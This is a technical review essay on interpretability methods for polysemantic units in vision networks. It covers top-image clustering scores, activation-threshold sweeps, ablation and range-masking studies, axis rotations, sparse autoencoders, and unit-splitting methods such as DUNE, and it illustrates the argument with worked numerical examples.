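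An AUROC of 0.987 shows that real units' patches have more structure than random data, but not that the index can tell polysemantic units from monosemantic ones. A unit that responds only to dogs would also differ from a random baseline if its patches grouped by breed or pose. Comparing each unit with units known to respond to one concept, or with artificial mixtures of two such units, would be more informative. Dreyer and colleagues used such mixtures as a control in their user study.

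The median unit in layer4 has a higher index than three quarters of the units in layer3, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. Deeper units may instead respond to things that are easier to name. The top layer3 units respond to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, which occur in many classes. A unit that responded to both fur and latticework would be polysemantic, but its clusters would match the class labels poorly, so *Q* would be low. Because two of the three components score higher when clusters match classes or names, the index could rise with depth even if the share of mixed units stayed the same.

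The rankings are also rather unstable. Using 40 patches per unit instead of 50 gives a ranking that correlates at only 0.42 with the original, although at least 40 of the 50 patches are the same. With 10 patches the correlation is 0.21. Replacing the text part of CLIP with another version gives *D* scores that correlate at about 0.21 with the originals. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust to reasonable changes in the settings, which seems inconsistent with these figures. I'd use the index to find candidates for closer inspection, but wouldn't rely much on the exact score of a single unit.

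### Swapping image patches

Clusters are only a pattern in the images, and the unit might be responding to something else in them. Gupta and Kumar therefore also edited images for 10 layer4 units with a high PSI, replacing the patch that activated the unit most in an image and measuring how the activation changed.

| Edit | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Aligned: a patch from the same cluster | +0.15 on average |
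| Non-aligned: a patch from another of the unit's clusters | decrease |
| Random: a patch taken from an unrelated unit | decrease |
| Shuffled position: an aligned patch pasted elsewhere in the image | about 0 at the original position |
| Ablate elsewhere: a change to another region | no similar increase |

The increase of 0.15 is relative to the unit's typical range of activation, and the difference from every control is statistically significant (p < 0.05). The comparison with random patches suggests that the cluster's content drives the unit. The shuffled-position control provides less evidence because the original patch stays where it was, so there is little reason to expect the activation there to change.

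The decrease in activation for non-aligned patches is puzzling, because all of a unit's clusters consist of patches from its top 50. A unit that responds to both columns and foliage should stay active when one replaces the other. Gupta and Kumar take the decrease as a sign that the unit is sensitive to the features of a particular cluster. It could also mean that the unit needs suitable surroundings, which a patch of foliage loses when it is pasted into a building. Either way, the test doesn't directly show that each cluster can activate the unit on its own. A better test would paste patches from both clusters onto the same neutral backgrounds and check that both raise the activation more than random patches do.

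### What the strongest images leave out

Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index can miss polysemanticity at moderate activations. This gap can be large. Suppose a unit is shown 10,000 images of cats and 10,000 of cars, and its activations for each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the average for cars one standard deviation lower. A random car would activate the unit more than a random cat about a quarter of the time, yet only about 2 of the 50 images that activate the unit most would show cars.

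A method based on top images can also miss a rare concept, even if the unit responds to it just as strongly. If cats are 100 times as common as cars, the top 50 images will more often than not contain no cars. Such a method would have missed buses for the GoogLeNet unit in the previous section that had none among its top 100 images.

More recent work still relies on small sets of top images. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) show the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activate a unit most, along with the unit's activation maps, and ask whether they reflect a single coherent visual feature. They found that in larger models, units with close counterparts in other networks were judged monosemantic more often, while the remaining units were judged monosemantic less often. They treat the judgements as a proxy for trends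 across many units, which seems right, since a unit that responds weakly to a second concept would pass this test.

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) selects units by the average CLIP similarity of their top 20 images, which is essentially the clarity score. A language model then describes the images in a sentence, and two models judge from captions whether the sentence fits. The sentence fit about 83% of the images according to one model and 82% according to the other. This is encouraging, but the units were selected for having similar top images, and the result doesn't cover their weaker activations.

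A score can avoid relying on a fixed set of top images by weighting every image by its activation. The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), rescales a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and averages the similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations. Suppose the unit in the invented example gives 1 on each of 1,000 cats, 0.3 on each of 1,000 cars and 0 on everything else. The weak response to cars lowers the score to about 0.55, from the 0.80 it would be if the unit ignored cars.

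A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a unit responds to several concepts. A unit that responds to one concept but has a small positive activation on most images would also score poorly, because there are so many of these images. This may partly explain why even the best ordinary unit scored only 0.01 in every layer of CLIP that the paper tested. In the accompanying user study, people agreed with the score about which of two sets of images was more focused in 79.0% of cases, rising to 93.5% for the largest differences in score. But they were again looking at highly activating images, so the study provides little evidence about whether the weighting treats weak activations sensibly.

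A threshold sweep complements the top images by covering the weaker activations directly. In the dataset from the previous section, A and B each cover 200 of 10,000 positions. We can add a unit that gives values from 6 to 10 on both. Its IoU with "A" is 0.20 at an activation threshold of 9, 0.43 at 7, and 0.50 from 6 down to 2. The normalised area is 0.81, slightly higher than the clean unit's 0.75, so the match is stable even though it is never good.

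| Unit | Strongest images | Threshold sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: responds to A | one tight group | "A" scores well, and no unrelated concept rises as the threshold loosens |
| Strong plus weak: A, and B less strongly | one tight group, the same as for a clean unit | "A" leads at tight thresholds, and the curve for "B" rises at looser ones |
| Two equal: A and B | two tight groups, if both are common enough | "A" and "B" both score poorly at every threshold, and "A or B" scores well |
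| Diffuse: no consistent concept | no tight groups, even after clustering | every concept scores poorly |

In a sweep, a unit that responds equally to two concepts can look like one with a diffuse response unless the combination is also scored. A sweep also works only for annotated concepts. Analyzing the strongest images doesn't require annotations, but it can't distinguish a clean unit from one with a weak second response. Using both methods covers most of these gaps. A diffuse result is still ambiguous, because the unit might respond to something abstract, such as a silvery texture, that neither the embedding nor the list of concepts captures.

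One could also combine the two approaches by clustering images from several activation ranges, for example 50 images from each. If the images in the strongest range show cats and those in a weaker range include a tight cluster of cars, the unit may have a secondary response to cars. None of the methods above does this. It would need a baseline of random images, since 50 images from a large dataset can include some similar ones by chance.

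### When two clusters are one concept

Separate clusters can also have something in common that explains the unit's response. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet50 that uses a mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. CLIP would probably put the dogs and the mops in different clusters, and their class labels also differ, but the unit may respond to white cords. Dreyer and colleagues also found a unit in a VGG-13 that responds to both flamingo feathers and sunsets. It could be responding to two concepts or to a pinkish colour.

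Altered images can help to decide whether a unit responds to several concepts or to one feature they share. If pink fabric activates the flamingo unit and a black-and-white photograph of a flamingo doesn't, colour is the better explanation. If the black-and-white flamingo still activates it, and so does a sunset, the case for two concepts is stronger.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, distinguishes polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, whose clusters share a meaning, much as Olah and colleagues do. It describes this distinction as subjective for now. Whether related concepts should count as one depends partly on what "interpretable" means, but choosing a score already commits the researcher to an answer.

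For example, suppose a unit responds to two breeds of dog, and pictures have a similarity of 0.85 within a breed and 0.7 between breeds. The average silhouette is 0.5, compared with 0.78 for the cats and cars, and *Q* is 1 in both cases if each cluster contains a single class. Dreyer and colleagues' polysemanticity score is only 0.19 for the dogs, compared with 0.88 for the cats and cars. The silhouette measures the distance between clusters relative to their spread, so two tight groups of dogs look well separated. The polysemanticity score depends mainly on the absolute difference between the clusters.

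The number of clusters also affects the result. K-means always returns the specified number of clusters, and both PSI and the polysemanticity score require at least two. Two clusters are also too few for some units. If a unit responds equally to cats, cars and flowers, two of these concepts have to share a cluster, and the polysemanticity score is 0.84, slightly lower than for cats and cars alone. PSI can use up to five clusters, though most units with a high index get two or three.

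*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* instead sets a maximum distance, which determines the number of clusters. This allows a unit to have one cluster, but the right distance depends on the scale of the embeddings. The paper uses 15 for the layer it studies, which wouldn't carry over to cosine distances between CLIP embeddings. Only three of the top 100 images for its polysemantic example neuron are dominated by a net-like pattern, so a slightly different setting could plausibly change whether the nets count as a concept. Methods that split a unit after detecting a mixture depend on these choices too. *DUNE* (2026), for instance, also starts from the strongest activations and assumes that a polysemantic unit's concepts will all appear among them.

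*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* computes distances from the network's own activations, while the other methods use a separate model. A separate model is useful for finding groups that look different to people, but the network under study may represent those groups similarly. Conversely, Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may represent the two kinds of stripes quite differently.

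An outside model can also fail to distinguish patterns that matter in a specialized field. For a network that diagnoses skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, because a general model might put two medically distinct patterns in the same cluster. It's therefore worth repeating the clustering with a second embedding model and with the network's own activations. If the groups appear in only one of the clusterings, the evidence for two concepts is weak until someone has looked at the images.

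## Do weak responses affect what the network does?

A unit's weak response to cars would hardly matter if it didn't affect the layers above. The unit's label might still change at loose thresholds, but its strongest activations would be enough to explain what the unit does in the network. Patch swaps can't show whether the weak response affects those layers, because they test which inputs activate the unit.

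A weak activation can have no effect on the next convolutional layer by itself but still affect it in combination with others. Suppose a filter in that layer gives the unit a weight of 1, subtracts 4, and replaces negative results with zero. An activation of 8 then produces an output of 4, and an activation of 3 produces an output of 0. But if a second unit with the same weight also has an activation of 3 at the same position, the two together produce an output of 2.

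### How averaging treats weak responses

In ResNets, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each unit's activation map with its average over all positions. The network then computes a score for each class *c* as a weighted sum of these averages:

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k,\qquad \bar a_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_k(p)$$

Here $a_k(p)$ is the activation of unit *k* at position *p*, *P* is the number of positions, and $w_{c,k}$ and $b_c$ are learned constants. No step discards small values.

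The mixed unit from the earlier example averages 8 on concept A, 5 on concept B and 1 everywhere else. In images with 100 positions, it gives the following averages.

| Image | Sum of activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 100 × 1 = 100 | 1.00 |
| A at 4 positions | 4 × 8 + 96 × 1 = 128 | 1.28 |
| B at 4 positions | 4 × 5 + 96 × 1 = 116 | 1.16 |
| B at 7 positions | 7 × 5 + 93 × 1 = 128 | 1.28 |

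The second and fourth images have the same average, so this unit contributes the same amount to every class score in both. If its weight for some class is 2, each image scores 0.56 higher for that class than an image with neither concept. A response that is weak at each position can therefore contribute as much as a stronger one if it covers enough of the image. But at τ = 0.5%, the unit's activation threshold is 9, so the mask contains no positions of B.

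In the invented dataset of 10,000 positions, the top 0.5% of positions supply only about 4% of the unit's summed activation, while positions that show neither concept supply 79%. This background activation adds about 1 to every image's average, so it does little to distinguish one image from another, and its large share doesn't make it the most important part. Setting it to zero would still shift each class score by an amount that depends on that class's weight, which could change the prediction for images where two classes were nearly tied.

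### Masking one range of activation

La Rosa and colleagues tested directly whether networks use weak activations. They masked one range of activations at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. They reasoned that masking an unused range should never change a prediction. For comparison, they also masked the top 0.5% of activations, the part that Network Dissection labels.

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
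|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

They conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa's thesis, specifies that the masking was done in the last layer of the feature extractor, the part of the network before the final classification. La Rosa argues that if the network relied only on the highest activations, masking them should change far more predictions than masking the others, which did not happen. La Rosa therefore sees no good reason to leave the lower activations out of an explanation.

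The result is good evidence against the view that only the strongest activations count, but missing details limit what it shows about single units. The paper doesn't name the network used for this test (its default is the ResNet18 trained on scenes) or say how many units were masked at once. It was probably many, since it would be surprising if masking part of one unit in a layer of hundreds changed 13% of predictions. In that case, weak activations matter collectively, but a particular unit's second response might still have no effect.

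Units have many more low activations than high ones, so masking range 2 presumably altered far more positions than masking the top 0.5%. Both changed the same number of predictions, so a single strong activation probably matters much more than a single weak one. A useful control would have been to mask an equal number of activations chosen at random.

The lowest range is the hardest to interpret. It nearly always gets a default label, yet masking it changed almost 10% of predictions. Its activations may carry information that the labels miss, or they may act like the constant background in the example, which later layers have learned to rely on even though it contains little information about the image. Replacing each activation with a typical background value, instead of masking it, would help distinguish these explanations.

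### How a unit's effect is spread over images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did remove units one at a time. They set each unit of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on each image in the ImageNet validation set. The effect $I_k$ of unit *k* is the average of two changes, in accuracy and in loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), each divided by the network's total. They then ranked the *N* images by the unit's average activation and computed the share of the total effect that falls on the top fraction β:

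$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I_k(\mathbf{x}_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|I_k(\mathbf{x}_j)|}$$

If a unit mattered equally for every image, this share would equal β. The table splits their results into bands, for the network's first layer and for the last of its four main stages.

| Images, ranked by the unit's activation | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last stage |
|---|---|---|
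| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Next 1.8% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Next 8% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Next 40% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 44.8% | 15.5% |

In the last stage, an image in the top 0.2% by activation contributes about ten times as much to a unit's effect as the average image. But these images are so few that they account for only 2% of the effect, while the images outside the top 10% account for about 61%. Many methods use only the 100 images that most activate a unit, so they cover only that 2% of its effect.

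These shares may somewhat overstate the importance of weak responses. The formula adds up absolute values, so tiny changes in loss count whether they help or harm the prediction, and such changes can occur on a great many images. Also, because the images are ranked by average activation, the measure doesn't fully separate strong responses from weak ones.

Oikarinen and Weng also found a unit whose weaker activations look like a second concept. Unit 136 in the last stage activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Unit 140 is mostly monosemantic and activates at different levels for different kinds of birds. Context may confound the result for unit 136, because photographs of sled dogs often contain snow. Dogs photographed indoors would be a better test.

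They describe such units with a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to all of the unit's activations instead of only the strongest. To test a description, they replace the unit's real activations with the ones it predicts and measure how much the network's loss changes. A perfect description scores 1, and a description scores 0 if it does no better than always predicting the unit's average activation. Network Dissection's labels score 0.017, and the weighted sums score 0.043 or 0.073, depending on how the concepts are annotated. Part of the gain may come from using more concepts rather than covering the weaker activations. All the scores are very low, so even the best descriptions capture little of what these units contribute.

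*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) examines mid-level activations of output neurons. On a synthetic dataset, these activations revealed aspects of the layer below that the maximal activations didn't. So weaker activations can contain information, but output neurons have no later layers that could use it.

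### What removing a whole unit can show

Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment described earlier for all 365 scene classes, in the same layer and without retraining the network. They ranked the units by importance for each class on the training images and measured the damage on separate validation images.

Setting a class's 20 most important units to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling that class from the others to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Setting the other 492 units to zero lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. In the second case, accuracy for ski resorts fell by 3.7 points, although the network's accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. So recognizing a class depends heavily on a few units, which are not interchangeable with the rest.

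Removing the 20 ski resort units lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points, or about 250 of the 36,500 validation images. Only 100 of the validation images show ski resorts, so most of the loss must fall on other classes. Those classes might depend on the same strong responses, since snow also appears in other scenes, or they might equally depend on weaker responses to something else.

The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because zeroing a unit removes its strong and weak responses together. If removing a "snow" unit lowers accuracy on a class without any snow, that suggests the unit also responds to something else, but doesn't show how strongly. If removal has no effect on a class, a helpful response and a harmful one may have cancelled out. Bau and colleagues found that removing the least important units can improve accuracy on a single class, so some responses are harmful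 to some classes.

They also found that units that matter to more classes tend to match their labels better. Mattering to several classes is therefore not in itself a sign that a unit is polysemantic. For example, a unit that responds only to snow is useful for recognizing many winter scenes.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measures the drop in accuracy for each class and summarises a unit by its largest drop. This is a reasonable way to find units that specialise in one class, but the full list of drops is more useful for studying secondary responses because it also includes any smaller effects on unrelated classes.

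### Ranges in language models

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compares removing a range of a neuron's activations with removing the whole neuron. It studies only language models, and its concepts are categories of text, such as sports or business news. For each category, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often have different averages and limited overlap.

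NeuronLens assigns each category a range of activations, from 2.5 standard deviations below the category's average to 2.5 above. It sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the target category's range. The experiments applied this to the neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the target category, using the top 50% in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. AG-News has four categories and DBPedia-14 has fourteen. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

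| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

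Removing the range harms the target category almost as much as removing the whole neurons. This is almost guaranteed, because the range covers about 99% of a bell curve, so the neurons are set to zero for almost every text in the target category. The effect on other categories is more informative. In GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, removing whole neurons harms them by 15.4 points, while removing the range harms them by 1.5. Llama's general ability to predict text also suffers less with range removal. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, rises from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when whole neurons are removed.

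Range removal does not always have the advantage. BERT lost no accuracy on the other categories under either method, and for GPT-2 on AG-News, confidence in the other categories fell further with range removal (22 points against 16). Range removal should also have some advantage because it changes fewer activations. Removing equally large ranges chosen at random would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right range.

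Llama still loses 48 to 66 points on the other categories, which suggests that the ranges overlap substantially. If the activations for two categories follow equally wide bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one category contains 69% of the activations for the other. With averages four standard deviations apart, it contains 7%.

No one seems to have published a replication of this experiment in a vision network. The results may not carry over. The neurons studied here can take negative values, while most vision units' activations cluster at zero, so a weak response to a concept might not form a separate bell curve. The closest vision experiment is the range masking by La Rosa and colleagues, but they counted changed predictions without reporting which classes were affected.

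### An experiment for a single unit

Combining these methods could settle the question for a unit like 136 in the ResNet-50. No published study seems to have done this, so the design below is hypothetical.

1. On half of the images, find the range of activations that the unit gives on dogs, and its typical activation where there are neither dogs nor snow.
2. On the other half, replace every activation in the dog range with that typical value. Using zero would also remove the unit's constant background.
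3. Record the change in the score of every class, separately for dogs without snow, snow without dogs, and images with neither.
4. Repeat this for the snow range. As a control, lower the averages of randomly chosen other units by the same amounts.

The score of the correct class relative to its competitors is a better measure than changed predictions, because one unit among 2,048 will rarely change a prediction by itself. If replacing the dog range lowers the correct breed's relative score on dog photographs by more than the control does, the network uses the weak response to recognise dogs. If the score rises instead, the response affects the network but works as interference, perhaps by making dogs look slightly more like ski slopes. If the change is no larger than in the control, the response to dogs has no special importance, and the instability of the unit's label at loose thresholds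 matters little for this network's predictions.

For a unit in the last convolutional layer, the saved activation maps and the weights are enough to calculate how changing its weak responses affects the class scores, without running the network again. Each score changes by the class's weight for that unit times the change in the unit's average activation. For a unit in an earlier layer, the edited maps have to pass through the rest of the network, where later filters may remove a weak response or combine it with others.

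## Are there cleaner directions where single units are mixed?

Unit 136 in the previous section activates strongly for snow and more weakly for dogs. If another unit in the same layer activates only for dogs, subtracting some of its output from unit 136 would leave a cleaner signal for snow. The layer as a whole would then represent snow and dogs separately, and they would seem mixed only when units are examined one at a time. A weighted combination of units like this is called a direction, and several methods search for directions that match one concept better than any single unit does.

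### Why units mix concepts

One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents cats, cars and flowers. A cat activates the first unit at 1, a car activates the second at 1, and a flower activates both at 0.7. The last two columns of the table show directions that combine the units, with negative results replaced by zero.

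| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat direction (unit 1 − unit 2) | Flower direction (unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A flower | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A cat and a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 also responds weakly to flowers, because three features have to share two units. The directions are clean for the first three images. In the fourth, the cat direction misses the cat, and the flower direction has its highest value even though there is no flower. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beak and a car mirror.

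Units can also be mixed without superposition. Suppose the two units represent only cats and cars, but a cat activates them at 1 and 0.5, and a car at 0.5 and 1. Each unit then has a secondary response half as strong as its main one. A change of axes removes this mixture completely. For example, unit 1 minus half of unit 2 is 0.75 for a cat, with or without a car, and 0 for a car alone.

Hesse and colleagues name both causes and call the second a "non-privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the network favours single units over other directions. A unit's score curves can't show which cause is responsible, since both produce a weaker response to a second concept.

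### The rotation experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units differ from random combinations of units. Earlier research had found no difference. If that were right, labelling units would be no more meaningful than labelling any other direction.

They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated the layer's axes at random. Each new axis is a weighted combination of all 256 units, and the new axes are still at right angles to one another. If *f*(**x**) is the layer's output, *Q* the rotation and *g* the rest of the network, the later layers can undo the rotation exactly:

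$$g\big(Q^{\top}Q\,f(\mathbf{x})\big)=g\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The rotated layer therefore contains the same information and supports the same predictions. But Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts among the rotated axes than among the original units. Smaller rotations lowered the number less. Ten random rotations of each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, also lowered it.

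Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from rotated axes. They froze the convolutional layers of a trained network and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.9% after retraining on the original axes, and 51.7% after retraining on the rotated ones. So rotation can make a layer much harder to label with almost no effect on accuracy.

Units match named concepts far more often than random directions do, probably because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which favours the units as axes during training. But a random direction is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, it gives each unit a weight of about 1/16. If one unit outputs 10 for horses, horses change the value along the random direction by only about 0.6. If the other units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, together they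 change it by about 1. Even a badly mixed unit could therefore match "horse" better than a random direction does.

The experiment also gives each unit one label at one activation threshold, the top 0.5%. A unit that responds strongly to horses and weakly to cars counts as a horse detector, so the result doesn't show that units are clean. It also doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen rotation would give cleaner directions than the units.

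A direction can look clean at its strongest activations and still match its concept poorly, a caution that applies to the methods below. The images that most activated one of the rotated axes seemed to show heads very consistently, but its IoU with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

A result in the same paper hints that training can mix units through the choice of axes. An AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, had far fewer detectors than the ordinary version, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes while it learns.

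### Better axes for a whole layer

Doumanoglou and colleagues look for a good rotation without using concept labels. They observe that some concepts exclude each other. An image patch that shows a car doesn't show a plane or the sky, so only one of the detectors for these three concepts should respond to it. They therefore adjust a set of directions, each with its own threshold, until only a small fraction respond at each position. The directions have to stay at right angles to one another, as in a rotation.

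The paper reports that the new directions do better than ordinary units on both of its scores, S¹ and S². Some of the gain may come from the learned thresholds, which the ordinary units don't have. Giving the ordinary units learned thresholds too would show how much the directions themselves contribute.

Their objective also doesn't guarantee that each direction responds to one concept. A direction that responds to both cats and cars satisfies it, because few patches show both. Such mixed directions are especially likely under superposition, since a layer can't have more directions at right angles than it has units. The scores also cover only one threshold per direction.

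Losch and colleagues change the network instead. They insert a narrow layer, the *semantic bottleneck*, so that later layers depend on far fewer units. In the supervised version, annotated images tie each unit to a chosen concept. The unsupervised version uses no labels and pushes the layer towards a single active unit at each position. Both versions raised AUiC several-fold over ordinary layers, while segmentation accuracy stayed close to that of the original network. As explained earlier, layers that output only 0 or 1 get high stability scores nearly automatically, so those scores add little evidence that the new units are clean.

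### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, a layer needs more directions than it has units. A *sparse autoencoder* learns such a set. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns a layer's output **v** into a longer list of activations φ(**v**), and a decoder, which tries to rebuild **v** from that list. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\phi_j(\mathbf{v})|$$

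where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises active units, so the autoencoder has to describe each image with a few of them. Other versions drop this term and keep only the *K* largest activations. *Matryoshka* autoencoders also require the first part of the list to give a reasonable reconstruction by itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* trained autoencoders on five layers of CLIP, with *K* = 20, and compared their units with the original ones using the MonoSemanticity score. The best original unit scored only 0.01. When the autoencoder had no more units than the original layer, its best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.73 for a standard autoencoder and between 0.82 and 0.86 for a Matryoshka one. About 90% of units in an equally wide Matryoshka autoencoder scored higher than the original units. These autoencoders had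 no extra room for features, so sparsity must also contribute to the higher scores.

With 64 times as many units, the best score was 1.00 in every layer. This is partly expected, because the best of many units tends to score higher than the best of a few. Scores across the whole set improved only up to four times the original width and then fell, eventually below those of the autoencoder with the original width. A score of 1.00 also requires nearly identical images, so a unit with that score may be responding to a handful of near-duplicates.

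The score includes weaker activations, so it is more relevant to threshold stability than a test on top images. But the autoencoder keeps only the 20 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which acts something like a built-in activation threshold. If a car's activation on a unit is too weak to be among those 20, the unit outputs 0 for that car, and a threshold sweep would show no response. The weak response might have moved to a different unit, or the autoencoder might have dropped it.

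The reconstruction error roughly measures how much an autoencoder loses. A Matryoshka autoencoder on CLIP's last layer reproduced 74.9% of the variance in the layer's output with *K* = 50, 66.8% with *K* = 20, and only 31.3% with *K* = 1, although stricter sparsity gave higher MonoSemanticity scores. So the cleaner units describe an approximation of the layer, and a secondary response could be in the third of the variance that the autoencoder missed at *K* = 20.

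Replacing a layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowers accuracy more in some networks than in others. *DUNE* did this to the last layer of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, using an autoencoder eight times as wide. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to about 82.1% for two common types of autoencoder. In a transformer trained with labels, accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points.

The learned directions also depend on the random starting values. Across three training runs of the same Matryoshka autoencoder on the same data, the best-matched directions had an average similarity of only 51%. The average was 87% for an "archetypal" autoencoder, a type designed to be stable. This dependence makes it harder to argue that any one set of directions consists of the network's own features.

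### Splitting a single unit

Other methods start from one mixed unit and look for a direction for each of its concepts. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* clusters the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. It describes each image by the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 units. It then averages these descriptions within each cluster and rescales the result to length 1 to get the cluster's direction. Neuron 35 yields one direction for apples and another for sports scenes. The third group, with the net-like pattern, gets no direction because it has fewer than five images. Only 52 of the 100 images remain after the method removes outliers.

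Eight people, three of them experts, looked at images with high values along the new directions. They always picked out the image that came from a different direction, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test is small, but it supports the claim that the images with the highest values along each direction share a theme.

The paper also finds that the images in a cluster have a much higher cosine similarity with their new direction than with the unit's own axis. This is almost guaranteed, because the average of a cluster will nearly always be closer to the cluster's members than the unit's axis is. Even if a unit is five times as active as each of the other 2,047, an image's activations have a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with that unit's axis.

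Neither result covers weaker activations, since the 100 images are the top 0.08% of a dataset of 130,000 images. A direction that responds strongly to apples could also respond weakly to sports scenes without affecting the user study.

#### Splitting the weights

Hesse and colleagues split polysemantic units inside the network. To find them, they take units that matter to two classes and compare which units in the layer below drive the activation for each class. They treat a unit as polysemantic if the two patterns have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For example, unit 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two patterns have a similarity of 0.47.

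The method replaces such a unit with three new ones. The first keeps all the original incoming weights except those that matter mainly for the second class, and the second keeps all except those that matter mainly for the first class. Both include everything else, so the third unit contains the duplicated part, which the network subtracts. The result equals the original activation, so the network's predictions don't change.

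Averaged over all units that met the criterion, the first new unit had 114% of the original activation on images of the first class and −21% on images of the second. The second new unit had −9% and 125%. The residual unit was close to 0% for both. These averages suggest that the split works well for the two chosen classes, but they can't show how often a new unit still responds weakly to individual images of the wrong class.

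*DUNE* extends this idea to any number of concepts and needs no class labels. For each strong activation, it multiplies every incoming value by its weight to get the exact contribution of each unit in the layer below. It then rescales these contributions to a common length and clusters them, so that the clusters depend on which units contributed and not on how strongly. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters, and each cluster becomes a *subunit*. *DUNE* assigns each incoming weight to the subunits for which it clearly matters most, or shares it equally if it doesn't clearly matter more for any of them. The subunits always add up to the original unit.

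A hypothetical unit illustrates how the two methods differ. It computes a weighted sum of signals for fur (weight 1), wheels (0.6), petals (0.5) and edges (0.4). Dogs produce a fur signal of 8, cars a wheel signal of 7, and flowers a petal signal of 4. All three produce an edge signal of 2. Suppose both methods separate dogs from cars but don't detect the response to flowers.

| Image | Original unit | Hesse: dog unit | Hesse: car unit | Hesse: residual | DUNE: dog subunit | DUNE: car subunit |
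|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Car | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Flower | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Both methods separate dogs from cars well. At an activation threshold of 4, the original unit responds to both, while each new unit responds to only one. But the undetected response to flowers appears at full strength in both of Hesse's main units and at half strength in both DUNE subunits. Lowering the threshold for the "car" unit would still add flowers to its mask. Measuring the residual only on dogs and cars would also miss the flower response, because the residual is small for both.

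DUNE is better suited to finding weaker responses than the methods that use 100 images. In its main experiment, it keeps two random patches from each ImageNet training image and clusters the 400,000 patches that activate a unit most, roughly the top sixth. However, a cluster must contain at least 1,000 patches, so DUNE can still miss a rare concept.

DINOv2's accuracy barely changes after the split, from 84.3% to 84.29%, because the subunits add up to the original. Randomly splitting the weights into the same number of groups would also preserve accuracy, but it did little to make the units cleaner. The improvement therefore depends on how DUNE divides the weights.

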